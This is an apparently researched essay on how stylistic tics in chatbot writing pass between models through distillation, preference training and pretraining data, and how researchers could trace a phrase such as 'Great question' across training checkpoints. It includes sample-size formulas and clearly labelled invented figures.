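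OLMo 3 Instruct was trained on text from several other models in turn. The first round of fine-tuning teaches explicit reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues' dataset counts imply that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote about 78 per cent of the 7B model's examples in that round. DeepSeek R1 wrote about 12 per cent, including the conversational ones. If OLMo 3 Think writes "Wait" too often, QwQ's reasoning would be an obvious possible source. In the second round, which teaches ordinary chat, models wrote at least 48 per cent of the answers, counting only datasets whose origin is reasonably clear. OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteers' conversations, supplied 0.3 per cent of the prompts.

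Both projects removed answers that mentioned other models or their developers, presumably so that the student wouldn't claim to be ChatGPT. This filter doesn't remove the teacher's style from the remaining answers. Ettinger and colleagues also removed excessively repetitive examples, but such a filter would probably miss a phrase that appears once in each of 100,000 answers.

Selecting among a teacher's answers can make a phrase more common before the student is trained on them. Ling's developers had a language model judge candidate answers for creative writing and general questions against a checklist. Suppose a judge keeps 55 per cent of the answers that contain a particular opener and 45 per cent of those that don't. If the opener appears in 10 per cent of the candidates, it will appear in about 12 per cent of the SFT examples. This small increase comes from the judge's preference, but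 someone comparing checkpoints would attribute it to SFT.

Preference pairs can also carry one model's wording into another. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a development version of OLMo 3 Think on Qwen3 32B's answers, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used DPO to make it prefer those answers to Qwen3 0.6B's, the score rose to 72.9. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so it should have little or no effect on a phrase that both Qwen models use equally often, whereas SFT on the larger model's answers would pass that phrase on.

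### Whose style does the student learn?

The earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that wording does not come mostly from pretraining, because two different base models became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues. If wording did come mostly from pretraining, students with the same base model would write alike even if their teachers differed.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, in which students share a starting model but have different teachers. The students came from eight small models in the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Mistral families, and each learned from one of three sources, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers listed ten characteristic sentence patterns for each candidate teacher and checked how strongly the students reproduced them in new answers.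 The students mostly reproduced their own teacher's patterns. The teachers' patterns also recurred across two sets of prompts and across model sizes, so the students weren't just copying headings and other formatting.

The patterns that identify a teacher model are often grammatical. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) describes classifiers built to identify a student's teacher from the student's output. They did best with part-of-speech templates, which record the order of word classes, such as "determiner, adjective, noun", but not the words themselves. Features based only on which words occurred were less useful. So a student could plausibly inherit "it's not X, it's Y" as a sentence pattern and fill it with new words.

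But a student that learned its teacher's usual answer length could reveal which model taught it even if it inherited none of that model's tics. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) gives average answer lengths for several teachers on the same prompts. In one set, Gemma 3 27B's final answers averaged 566 words, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 289.

A tic can also pass to every student without helping to identify the teacher. If three teachers all overuse "underscore", their students may overuse it too, and the word won't help a classifier choose between the teachers. Lengthening the sentence-pattern lists caused the same problem, because the added patterns eventually included ones that the models shared. These methods are therefore better at detecting the habits of particular models than the habits that readers associate with AI writing in general.

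Testing for inheritance also requires an estimate of what the student would have written without the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* uses a reference model for comparison. For a student that started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the method was less accurate when the reference was a base model instead of an instruction-tuned one. A base model is a poor reference here because it differs from the student in all the student's assistant habits, including those the student had before distillation.

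### Traits that pass without the words

Imitation requires the student to see the phrase, but Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that some traits can pass from teacher to student in text that never mentions them. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune the student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, and may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

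If tics spread this way, deleting every example that contained a phrase wouldn't be enough to stop the phrase from spreading. But the effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests this with a skill instead of a favourite animal. Its researchers trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer about 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student that started from the same Qwen model as the teacher and was trained on those answers improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points. A control student, trained on answers from the original model, didn't improve. Nor did a student from the Nemotron family, which scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control and 9.8 per cent before any training.

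Subliminal learning therefore can't easily explain how OLMo 3 would acquire a habit from GPT-4.1, which has a different base model. It also isn't needed to explain this, because "Great question" appears in the teacher's answers, and a student can learn to imitate it whatever model it started from.

The effect could matter more when a developer trains a model on answers from another version of the same model. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data after the goblin episode. If the teacher and student shared a starting model, the remaining answers might still make the student slightly more likely to mention goblins. This is speculation, since these experiments concern preferences and skills, and nobody seems to have tried them with a verbal tic. The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests that the effect may also depend on LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small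 set of added parameters.

### Chatbot writing in pretraining data

Some developers say what machine-written text they add to their training data. The share of chatbot writing in ordinary web pages is much less certain, though people often say that the web is now full of it and that new base models have absorbed its style.

OLMo 3 is a documented case of a model trained on other models' writing. Over half of its midtraining mix was synthetic, and much of that came from models that had been through their own post-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on its predecessor, describes about 230 million tokens of mathematics by GPT-4o and 6.5 billion tokens of rewritten problems. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model that rewrote the problems. OLMo 3 reused this data, and Ettinger and colleagues added over 7 billion tokens of mathematical web pages rewritten by Qwen3.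 Qwen models therefore wrote or rewrote about 14 billion tokens of mathematics for the 100-billion-token mix, and also supplied reading-comprehension questions and reasoning traces. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini contributed worked reasoning about mathematics and code.

Mathematical text probably teaches a model few conversational openers. The example chats from Tülu 3 are more relevant, although their 1.1 billion tokens make up less than 0.02 per cent of the base model's training data. They came late in training, when models memorise most strongly, according to studies that Ettinger and colleagues cite. Most of the next stage's data also came from the midtraining mix, so the model may have been trained on some of the same chats again.

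Ettinger and colleagues separated the messages with blank lines, so the base model was trained on questions followed by a blank line and an answer, often written by GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Researchers who ask OLMo 3's base model a question in plain text may therefore get a reply in the style of those answers.

Developers have a good reason to keep adding such data. In a trial, including example chats and reasoning in one version of the midtraining mix raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and improved scores in every group of benchmarks.

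The documentation gives dates for web pages but doesn't identify who wrote them. About 5 per cent of OLMo 3's midtraining mix came from a crawl that ran from September 2024 to June 2025, well after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some of those pages surely contain chatbot text, but the dates don't show how much. Milička and colleagues sensibly caution that training on other models' outputs "cannot be excluded" for recent base models such as Llama, but they don't measure it.

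Base models provide indirect evidence. Llama 3.2 came out almost two years after ChatGPT, yet in Juzek and Ward's test its base version wrote "underscore" less than a third as often as people had in medical abstracts. Llama 3.1's base version used few em dashes in Freeburg's test. Any effect of chatbot pages on these models was too weak to make them overuse those features in ordinary prose.

That doesn't rule out an effect in conversation, where a small amount of chatbot text could have a large influence. Suppose 100,000 training documents include 1,000 answers by people, five of which open with "Great question", and 100 answers by chatbots, ten of which open that way. Chatbots wrote only one document in 1,000 but two thirds of the "Great question" openers, and their answers raise the overall rate among answers from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent. A model that learned to recognise chatbot conversations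 could use the opener 10 per cent of the time there and still continue a medical abstract as a person would.

In Fortier and colleagues' study, base models wrote uniform metaphors after the opening "Sure! Happy to help." The models could have inherited this uniformity from other models' writing, but people also write conventional things after a polite opening. A more direct test would be to count assistant phrases in the output of base models from before and after late 2022, which none of these studies did.

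### The immediate source and the first source

OLMo 3.1 32B may have learned to favour the word "serendipity" from SFT examples in which an invented tool returns it as a "random" word, though Parikh hasn't established this. Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 write the simulated tool exchanges in full, including the tool's output, so an OpenAI model probably chose the word. If these examples did teach OLMo the habit, it came directly from the SFT data and, before that, from whatever made OpenAI's models favour the word.

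Comparing a model's training stages can only identify the immediate source of a tic. Suppose the teacher's raters preferred an opener 55 per cent of the time and, with β at 0.1, this preference raised the opener's frequency from 1 to 7 per cent of the teacher's answers. A student that starts at 1 per cent and imitates the teacher perfectly also reaches 7 per cent. Its checkpoints show a log-odds increase of 2.0 at SFT, even though the increase is due entirely to the preferences of the teacher's raters.

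If the student's own raters have the same preference, preference training then raises the opener's rate from 7 to 36 per cent. The student's two steps are equal and both reflect raters' preferences, but the first happened at another company. Imitation alone would have passed the opener on at 7 per cent through any number of students.

Suppose the student's developer adds the teacher's chats to pretraining, and the base model already uses the opener in 7 per cent of chat-like answers. If SFT on the same teacher's outputs then leaves that rate unchanged, comparing the checkpoints would suggest that the tic came from pretraining, even though the same raters first made it common in both cases.

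A tic in a recent base model is therefore weak evidence that human writing made the tic frequent. The training data may reveal the immediate source, since anyone can search OLMo 3's examples for an opener and see which datasets contain it. But if GPT-4.1 wrote the answers in those datasets, only OpenAI can check whether GPT-4.1 learned the opener from raters, example answers or an older OpenAI model.

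## How would one test where a given tic comes from?

Only OpenAI can trace "Great question" back through GPT-4.1, but anyone can run most of the same investigation on an open model. Much of it takes little compute. Peng and colleagues needed about 25 hours of GPU time to generate answers from their 12 open checkpoints and score edited answers with reward models. Retraining takes far more compute, but it is the best way to find out what would have happened with different data. The figures for "Great question" in this section are invented examples.

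### Defining the opener and finding a human rate

Researchers need a fixed rule for what counts as the opener. The rule might count an answer if its first sentence praises the question, so that "What a good question" counts and "The great question of the age was slavery" doesn't. Researchers should write the rule before looking at any model's answers. A rule based on the finished model's output would include the variants that model uses most often and could miss those that are more common in the base model's output.

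Researchers should also read a sample of the hits and misses. When Peng and colleagues searched human writing for "not X, but Y", five of their 38 hits were quotations or comments on the wording. Their search of human text also accepted versions without a comma, which their search of model text excluded. That probably made the gap between models and people look smaller than it was. In a comparison of training stages, changing the search rule between stages could make a tic's frequency appear to change when it hadn't.

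The human rate should come from people doing the same task as the model. In the same study, people used the Mandarin contrast 1.30 times per 10,000 characters when answering general questions, 0.20 times in professional tasks and never in about 100,000 characters of role play. These rates rest on few uses, but they suggest that a single human average could be misleading.

A better baseline is a person's answer to the same question the model receives. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, used this kind of baseline with 707 everyday English conversations. Eight pairs of base and tuned Llama and Gemma models replaced one speaker's later turns, so each reply could be compared with what the person had said at that point. To test "Great question", researchers could give models forum questions that people answered before ChatGPT's release.

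Eberstadt also shows that the choice of measure can reverse a result. The study counted how often a reply reused grammatical structures from the previous turn. The tuned model reused more in all eight pairs, and the tuned models' odds of reusing a given structure were 1.56 times the base models'. But the tuned models' replies also contained more structures, which gave them more chances to match. Among replies with the same number of structures, the tuned models' odds were 0.60 times the base models'. Counts of contrasts and em dashes have the same problem, because a longer answer has more room for them. For the opener, the share of answers that begin with it is a suitable measure, because an answer has only one opening.

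### Choosing a model that has the tic

OLMo 3 is an obvious candidate because researchers can search the data from every stage. But if the finished model rarely says "Great question", studying its checkpoints won't show why other models say it so often. Peng and colleagues had this problem with the Mandarin contrast, which most of their open models used less than people do. Researchers can first check about 300 answers from the finished model. If none contains the phrase, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent, and another model would be a better choice.

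The checkpoints' labels also need checking. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) assembled matching base, SFT and DPO checkpoints for seven base models, then excluded two of the DPO comparisons from its averages. One DPO model had hardly changed in the parameters under study, and the other matched its SFT version to four decimal places. Anyone who measured a tic in those two would find no effect of DPO, because DPO had done almost nothing. The paper also lists Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as an SFT checkpoint, although Meta had trained it with DPO as well.

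### Prompting a base model fairly

A base model will answer a question if an answer is the natural continuation of the text. Researchers can write a plain transcript that labels each speaker, gives two or three complete exchanges as examples, and ends with the final question and the answerer's label. The example answers should be human-written and begin in different ways, none of them with praise. Every checkpoint then receives the same transcript.

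These examples can affect the result. If they contain no praise, a model may avoid praise too, and a base model may follow them more closely than a tuned one. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with different examples and with none. If the largest change appears at SFT with one set of examples and at DPO with another, the data don't support a conclusion about either stage.

The speaker's label matters for OLMo 3, which was trained on other chatbots' conversations before post-training. The label "Assistant" may prompt the base model to imitate those conversations, while a forum user name may not. If the opener appeared only after "Assistant", the model had probably learned it from chatbots' writing. Small changes of wording can have large effects on tuned models too. When Parikh asked models to name a gemstone, 30 per cent of the answers were "diamond". When a smaller group of models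 had to name "a precious stone", 88 per cent of the answers were "diamond".

The tuned checkpoints should also answer in their usual chat format, because that is how people use them. Suppose the base model uses the opener in 1 per cent of answers to the plain transcript, and the SFT model uses it in 2 per cent of answers to the plain transcript but 10 per cent in the chat format. SFT has then mostly taught the model to use the opener in the chat format. Comparing only the base model's 1 per cent with the SFT model's 10 per cent would hide this, because both the model and the prompt format differ.

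Researchers can also calculate the opener's probability without generating any answers. They add the opener to the end of the transcript and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. This can detect a phrase that the model would use once in 100,000 answers. Researchers would have to sample about 300,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a phrase at least once. The calculation also gives a separate probability for each prompt, so researchers can average the changes in log-odds across prompts and avoid the distortion from pooling them.

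The calculation covers only the wordings the researchers list. Sampling can find others, such as "Ooh, I love this one", so the two methods work best together. Parikh used a similar calculation for one-word answers, but gave the base models plain text and the tuned models a chat prompt. Giving every checkpoint the plain transcript as well would separate the effect of training from that of the format.

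### How many answers are enough?

A count of zero says little unless the sample is large. If a model uses an opener with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a zero 5 per cent of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n*. This gives the limit of about 1.5 per cent for "serendipity" in OLMo 3.1's base model, which never said the word in Parikh's 199 attempts. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts.

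To compare two checkpoints with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, researchers need roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

answers from each. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 1 per cent from 3 per cent takes about 765 answers per checkpoint. Telling 1 per cent from 2 per cent takes about 2,300, while 1 per cent against 7 per cent takes only about 160.

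These numbers assume that each answer is to a different prompt. A model tends to use an opener in nearly all of its answers to a given prompt or in hardly any, so repeated answers to that prompt add little information. With *m* answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of answers rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, it rises from 765 to about 4,200, so writing more prompts is better than collecting more answers to each one.

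The next table shows what researchers might find if they gave 2,000 prompts to each checkpoint and took one answer per prompt.

| Checkpoint | Answers with the opener | Share | Log-odds step | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 0.4% | | |
| SFT | 20 | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.10 to 1.74 |
| DPO | 140 | 7.0% | 2.01 | 1.54 to 2.48 |
| RL | 150 | 7.5% | 0.07 | −0.16 to 0.31 |

*Invented counts.*

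Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of answers with and without the opener before a stage, and *c* and *d* the corresponding numbers after it. The standard error of the step is √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The smallest count contributes most to this error. The SFT step is imprecise mainly because the base model used the opener only eight times.

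DPO looks like the more important stage here, but the data don't quite establish that its step is larger than SFT's. The difference between the two steps is 1.09, with an interval from −0.05 to 2.22. Both steps are calculated from the SFT count, so if that count is too low by chance, the SFT step looks too small and the DPO step too large.

The formula treats the checkpoints' answers as independent, although they respond to the same prompts. It is more accurate to draw many new sets of prompts at random from the original ones and recalculate the steps for each set. Peng and colleagues drew 5,000 such sets to estimate the uncertainty in the rates for the commercial models they studied.

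If the base count were zero instead of eight, the base rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent. Taking the SFT rate of 1 per cent at face value, the researchers could then say only that the SFT step was at least about 1.9.

### Crossing base models with recipes

A step measured in OLMo 3 reflects only one base model and one post-training recipe. To separate their contributions, researchers can apply several recipes to the same base model, and the same recipe to several base models. If the opener's frequency depends mostly on the recipe, changing the base model should make little difference. In a crossed experiment, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky found that cognitive biases depended more on the base model than on the recipe, but Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that the recipe matters more for wording.

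Researchers should compare results in log-odds as well as percentages. If preference training raises a tic's rate from 1 to 7 per cent in one base model and from 0.01 to 0.07 per cent in another, then in percentages it will seem to have affected only the first, although the log-odds rose by about the same amount in both.

Some of the necessary models already exist. *The Geometry of Learning*, for example, lists three tuned versions of Mistral 7B, including one trained with ORPO, a method that combines SFT and preference optimisation in a single stage. But their developers used different data and different methods, so a difference between the versions could come from either. For a clean comparison, researchers would have to train each combination themselves.

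Even then, the result for one tic may not apply to another. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 had learned from its SFT data as the model went through DPO and RLVR. The habits generally didn't disappear, but some became stronger and others weaker, and the paper found no simple way to predict which.

### Measuring the preference for the words

If the opener becomes much more common during preference training, researchers can test whether the words themselves raise the score from the judge or reward model. They could take 500 answers without praise, add "Great question!" to the start of each, and score both versions. For OLMo 3's reinforcement learning on general chat prompts, the judge to test would often be Qwen3 32B.

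A third version should begin with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "Here's an answer", in case the judge gives higher scores to longer introductions. It would also help to delete the opener from answers that a model wrote with it. If the score rises when the researchers add praise and falls when they remove it, clumsy editing is unlikely to explain the result.

DPO has no separate reward model, so one has to measure the preference for the opener in the training pairs. Only pairs in which exactly one answer has the opener are informative. If the preferred answer has it in 900 such pairs and the rejected answer has it in 600, the preferred answer has it 60 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 57.5 to 62.5 per cent.

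That preference might have nothing to do with praise. In many of OLMo 3's pairs, the preferred answer is the one from a larger model, so the opener would be more common in preferred answers if the larger model used it more often. Comparing answers of similar length from the same model would reduce this problem, if there are enough such pairs.

Counting the answers that contain a tic is also safer than counting its individual uses. Peng and colleagues found that one preferred answer in Tülu 3's data contained 41 of the 145 uses of the Mandarin contrast in all preferred answers. Removing the pairs for that prompt shrank the gap in the contrast's density between preferred and rejected answers by 74 per cent.

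### Retraining with different data

To find out whether the opener in the pairs caused the increase, researchers have to change the pairs and train again. Peng and colleagues propose such an experiment for the Mandarin contrast. It would edit only the pairs that contain the construction and keep the SFT starting point, the mix of data sources, the amount of training and the prompts the same. Repeating it with several random seeds would show how much the result varies between training runs.

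The researchers could test "Great question" by deleting the opening praise from both answers in every pair. If the DPO step fell from 2.0 to near zero in every run, the praise in the pairs would have caused most of the increase. If the step stayed near 2.0, the model must have learned to favor the opener from something else in the pairs, perhaps a general preference for friendliness. They could test for that preference by removing the pairs in which the preferred answer is much friendlier and comparing the resulting model with one trained after removing the same number of random pairs.

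Testing SFT works the same way, except that the researchers must repeat the later stages after editing the example answers. They should also do a run with both sets of data edited, in case either set alone can produce the tic.

The last stage of training is easier to test because the previous checkpoint is a model that skipped it. Comparing that checkpoint with the final model shows the causal effect of the last stage without any retraining, but not which data or rewards were responsible. Repeating all of pretraining would be too expensive for most researchers. They could instead repeat only its late stage with chatbot conversations removed from the data, or train much smaller models on data with and without the phrase, though small models may behave differently.

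Each retrained model is a single trial of its training recipe. Ten thousand answers give a precise rate for the tic in one model, but they don't measure how much that rate would vary if the same training were repeated.

| Possible result | What it would suggest | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The base model exceeds the human rate in every plain transcript | Pretraining alone can produce the excess, and the data may show whether people or chatbots wrote the source | Observational |
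| The rate rises at SFT to about its level in the example answers | The model probably imitated the examples | Observational |
| The rate rises at DPO, and preferred answers contain the opener more often | The pairs favour the opener or something that accompanies it | Observational |
| Adding the opener raises an answer's score | The judge likes the words | Causal for the score, not for the trained model |
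| The rate follows the recipe across several base models | Post-training largely determines the rate | Causal if the researchers trained every combination |
| Deleting the opener from the pairs removes the DPO step | The opener's presence in the pairs caused the step | Causal |
| Deleting it from the pairs leaves the DPO step unchanged | Other features of the pairs are enough to cause it | Causal |
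| The tic disappears only when the researchers edit the SFT and preference data together | Either stage can produce the tic alone | Causal |

### Bold type and greetings in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) carried out several of these steps on OLMo 2, without first choosing a habit to look for. For each test prompt, they ran the SFT and DPO checkpoints' answers through the SFT model, averaged the internal activations for each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference represents how DPO changed the answer. They did the same with the preferred and rejected answers in the training pairs, then looked for pairs whose difference pointed in a similar direction.

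Grouping the prompts and pairs by similarity revealed two changes of style. The DPO model put section titles in bold and gave longer replies to greetings. Xiao and Aranguri confirmed both by counting. Across 500 prompts from real users, the average number of bold markers per answer rose from about 1.1 after SFT to 6.1 after DPO. Replies to 16 short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34. When the user wrote "hello", the DPO model followed its offer of help with a second sentence inviting questions.

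One training pair that resembled the greeting change was about whether the model could speak Spanish. Both answers said yes and offered help, but the preferred one repeated the offer in several forms. This makes it plausible that such pairs taught the model to be wordier, but the similarity alone can't prove it. The bold count also doesn't adjust for answer length, so longer answers may account for part of the increase.

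Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model to study a safety failure. They didn't do this for either habit, because each test needed a full DPO run, but the method would suit a tic too. They ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by similarity to the unwanted change, removed the highest-ranked ones and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random pairs. In other runs they kept the pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

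The controls show why several training runs are necessary. The original DPO model showed the unwanted behaviour in 7.6 per cent of answers. When 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 random pairs were removed, the rate was 6.8, 8.2 or 6.7 per cent respectively. The intervals for the last two don't overlap, but they allow only for variation between prompts, so researchers who relied on them could mistake random differences in the data or training for a real effect. Swapping the answers in 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 5.0 per cent, so a study that swaps answers needs a control that swaps them in random pairs.

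A text search would be enough to find the pairs containing "Great question". The ranking would be more useful for finding pairs that reward friendliness in general, which no list of phrases can capture. Xiao and Aranguri put the cost of ranking all the pairs at about $30.

Their data came from 20 language models, so they could check which models had contributed most to the problem and retrain without those models' answers. Researchers could use the same method to test whether OLMo 2 had inherited an opener from a particular model. But removing a model's answers also removes everything else OLMo 2 would have learned from them, so deleting only the opener from those answers would be a more precise test.

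### Tracking stock phrases at Meta

A developer can make this kind of measurement routine. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team defined "artifact features", such as whether an answer contains "I feel like" or how many emojis it has. They compared these features in preferred and rejected answers, and tracked them in the model's output after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

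The team also compared the answers it accepted as SFT examples with those it rejected. To create many of these examples, it generated several answers to a user's message, scored them with a reward model, and kept the best one if its score was high enough. A phrase that raised the reward model's scores could therefore become more common during SFT, before any reinforcement learning.

Meta's model overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". The team wrote a program to remove or reduce them in the SFT data and in the conversations used as prompts for reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases then fell by 60 per cent in live use. This suggests that the data helped sustain the overuse, but the team changed the data for both stages together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

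Nie and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause in an experiment with emojis. They removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model during reinforcement learning, but the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps. They conclude that the model had copied and amplified the style of the earlier messages in its prompts.

That is possible, but the reward model could also have favoured the excited wording that tends to accompany emojis. Training on prompts without emojis, while still hiding emojis from the reward model, would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could adapt the experiment to "Great question" by deleting the opener from each answer before the reward model scores it. If the opener still spread, a direct reward for those words couldn't be the reason.

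### What outsiders can learn about closed models

The stage comparisons are impossible when a developer keeps its base model private. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of "it's not X, it's Y" in English, says RLHF is probably the main cause. It also says that it can't settle the question, because it compares human writing with the output of tuned models and includes no base models.

Outsiders can still measure changes between versions if they know how much the results vary when the model stays the same. Parikh repeated 31 of the one-word prompts on 41 models after about three months. On a measure where zero means identical answers, the average difference was 0.031 bits, compared with 0.028 between random halves of the same data. If a new version's answers differed by much more than that, the change would probably not be due to chance.

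The versions also need to be comparable. Parikh found that one-word answers from six major developers' models became more conventional with successive releases. Considering small and large models separately weakened the correlation from −0.27 to −0.12, which was no longer statistically significant. Part of the apparent trend may therefore have come from comparing large older models with small newer ones.

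How someone runs a model can also affect the results. Parikh ran the finished version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning both locally, in compressed form, and through an online service. Its average surprisal was 3.57 bits locally and 1.90 online, and its most common answer was the same in only 58 of the 96 categories. An outsider who compared a base model on their own computer with the finished model online could mistake such a difference for an effect of training.

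If a provider publishes its system prompt and also allows requests without it, outside researchers can experiment by running the same version of the model with and without the prompt. If "Great question" appeared in 20 per cent of answers with the prompt and 2 per cent without it, the provider could remove most of the tic by changing the prompt, regardless of how training led the model to respond to it that way.

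Outsiders depend on developers' reports to learn what role each training stage played. OpenAI's account of the goblins and Meta's account of its stock phrases both contain information nobody else could have obtained, but the companies chose which cases and figures to publish.
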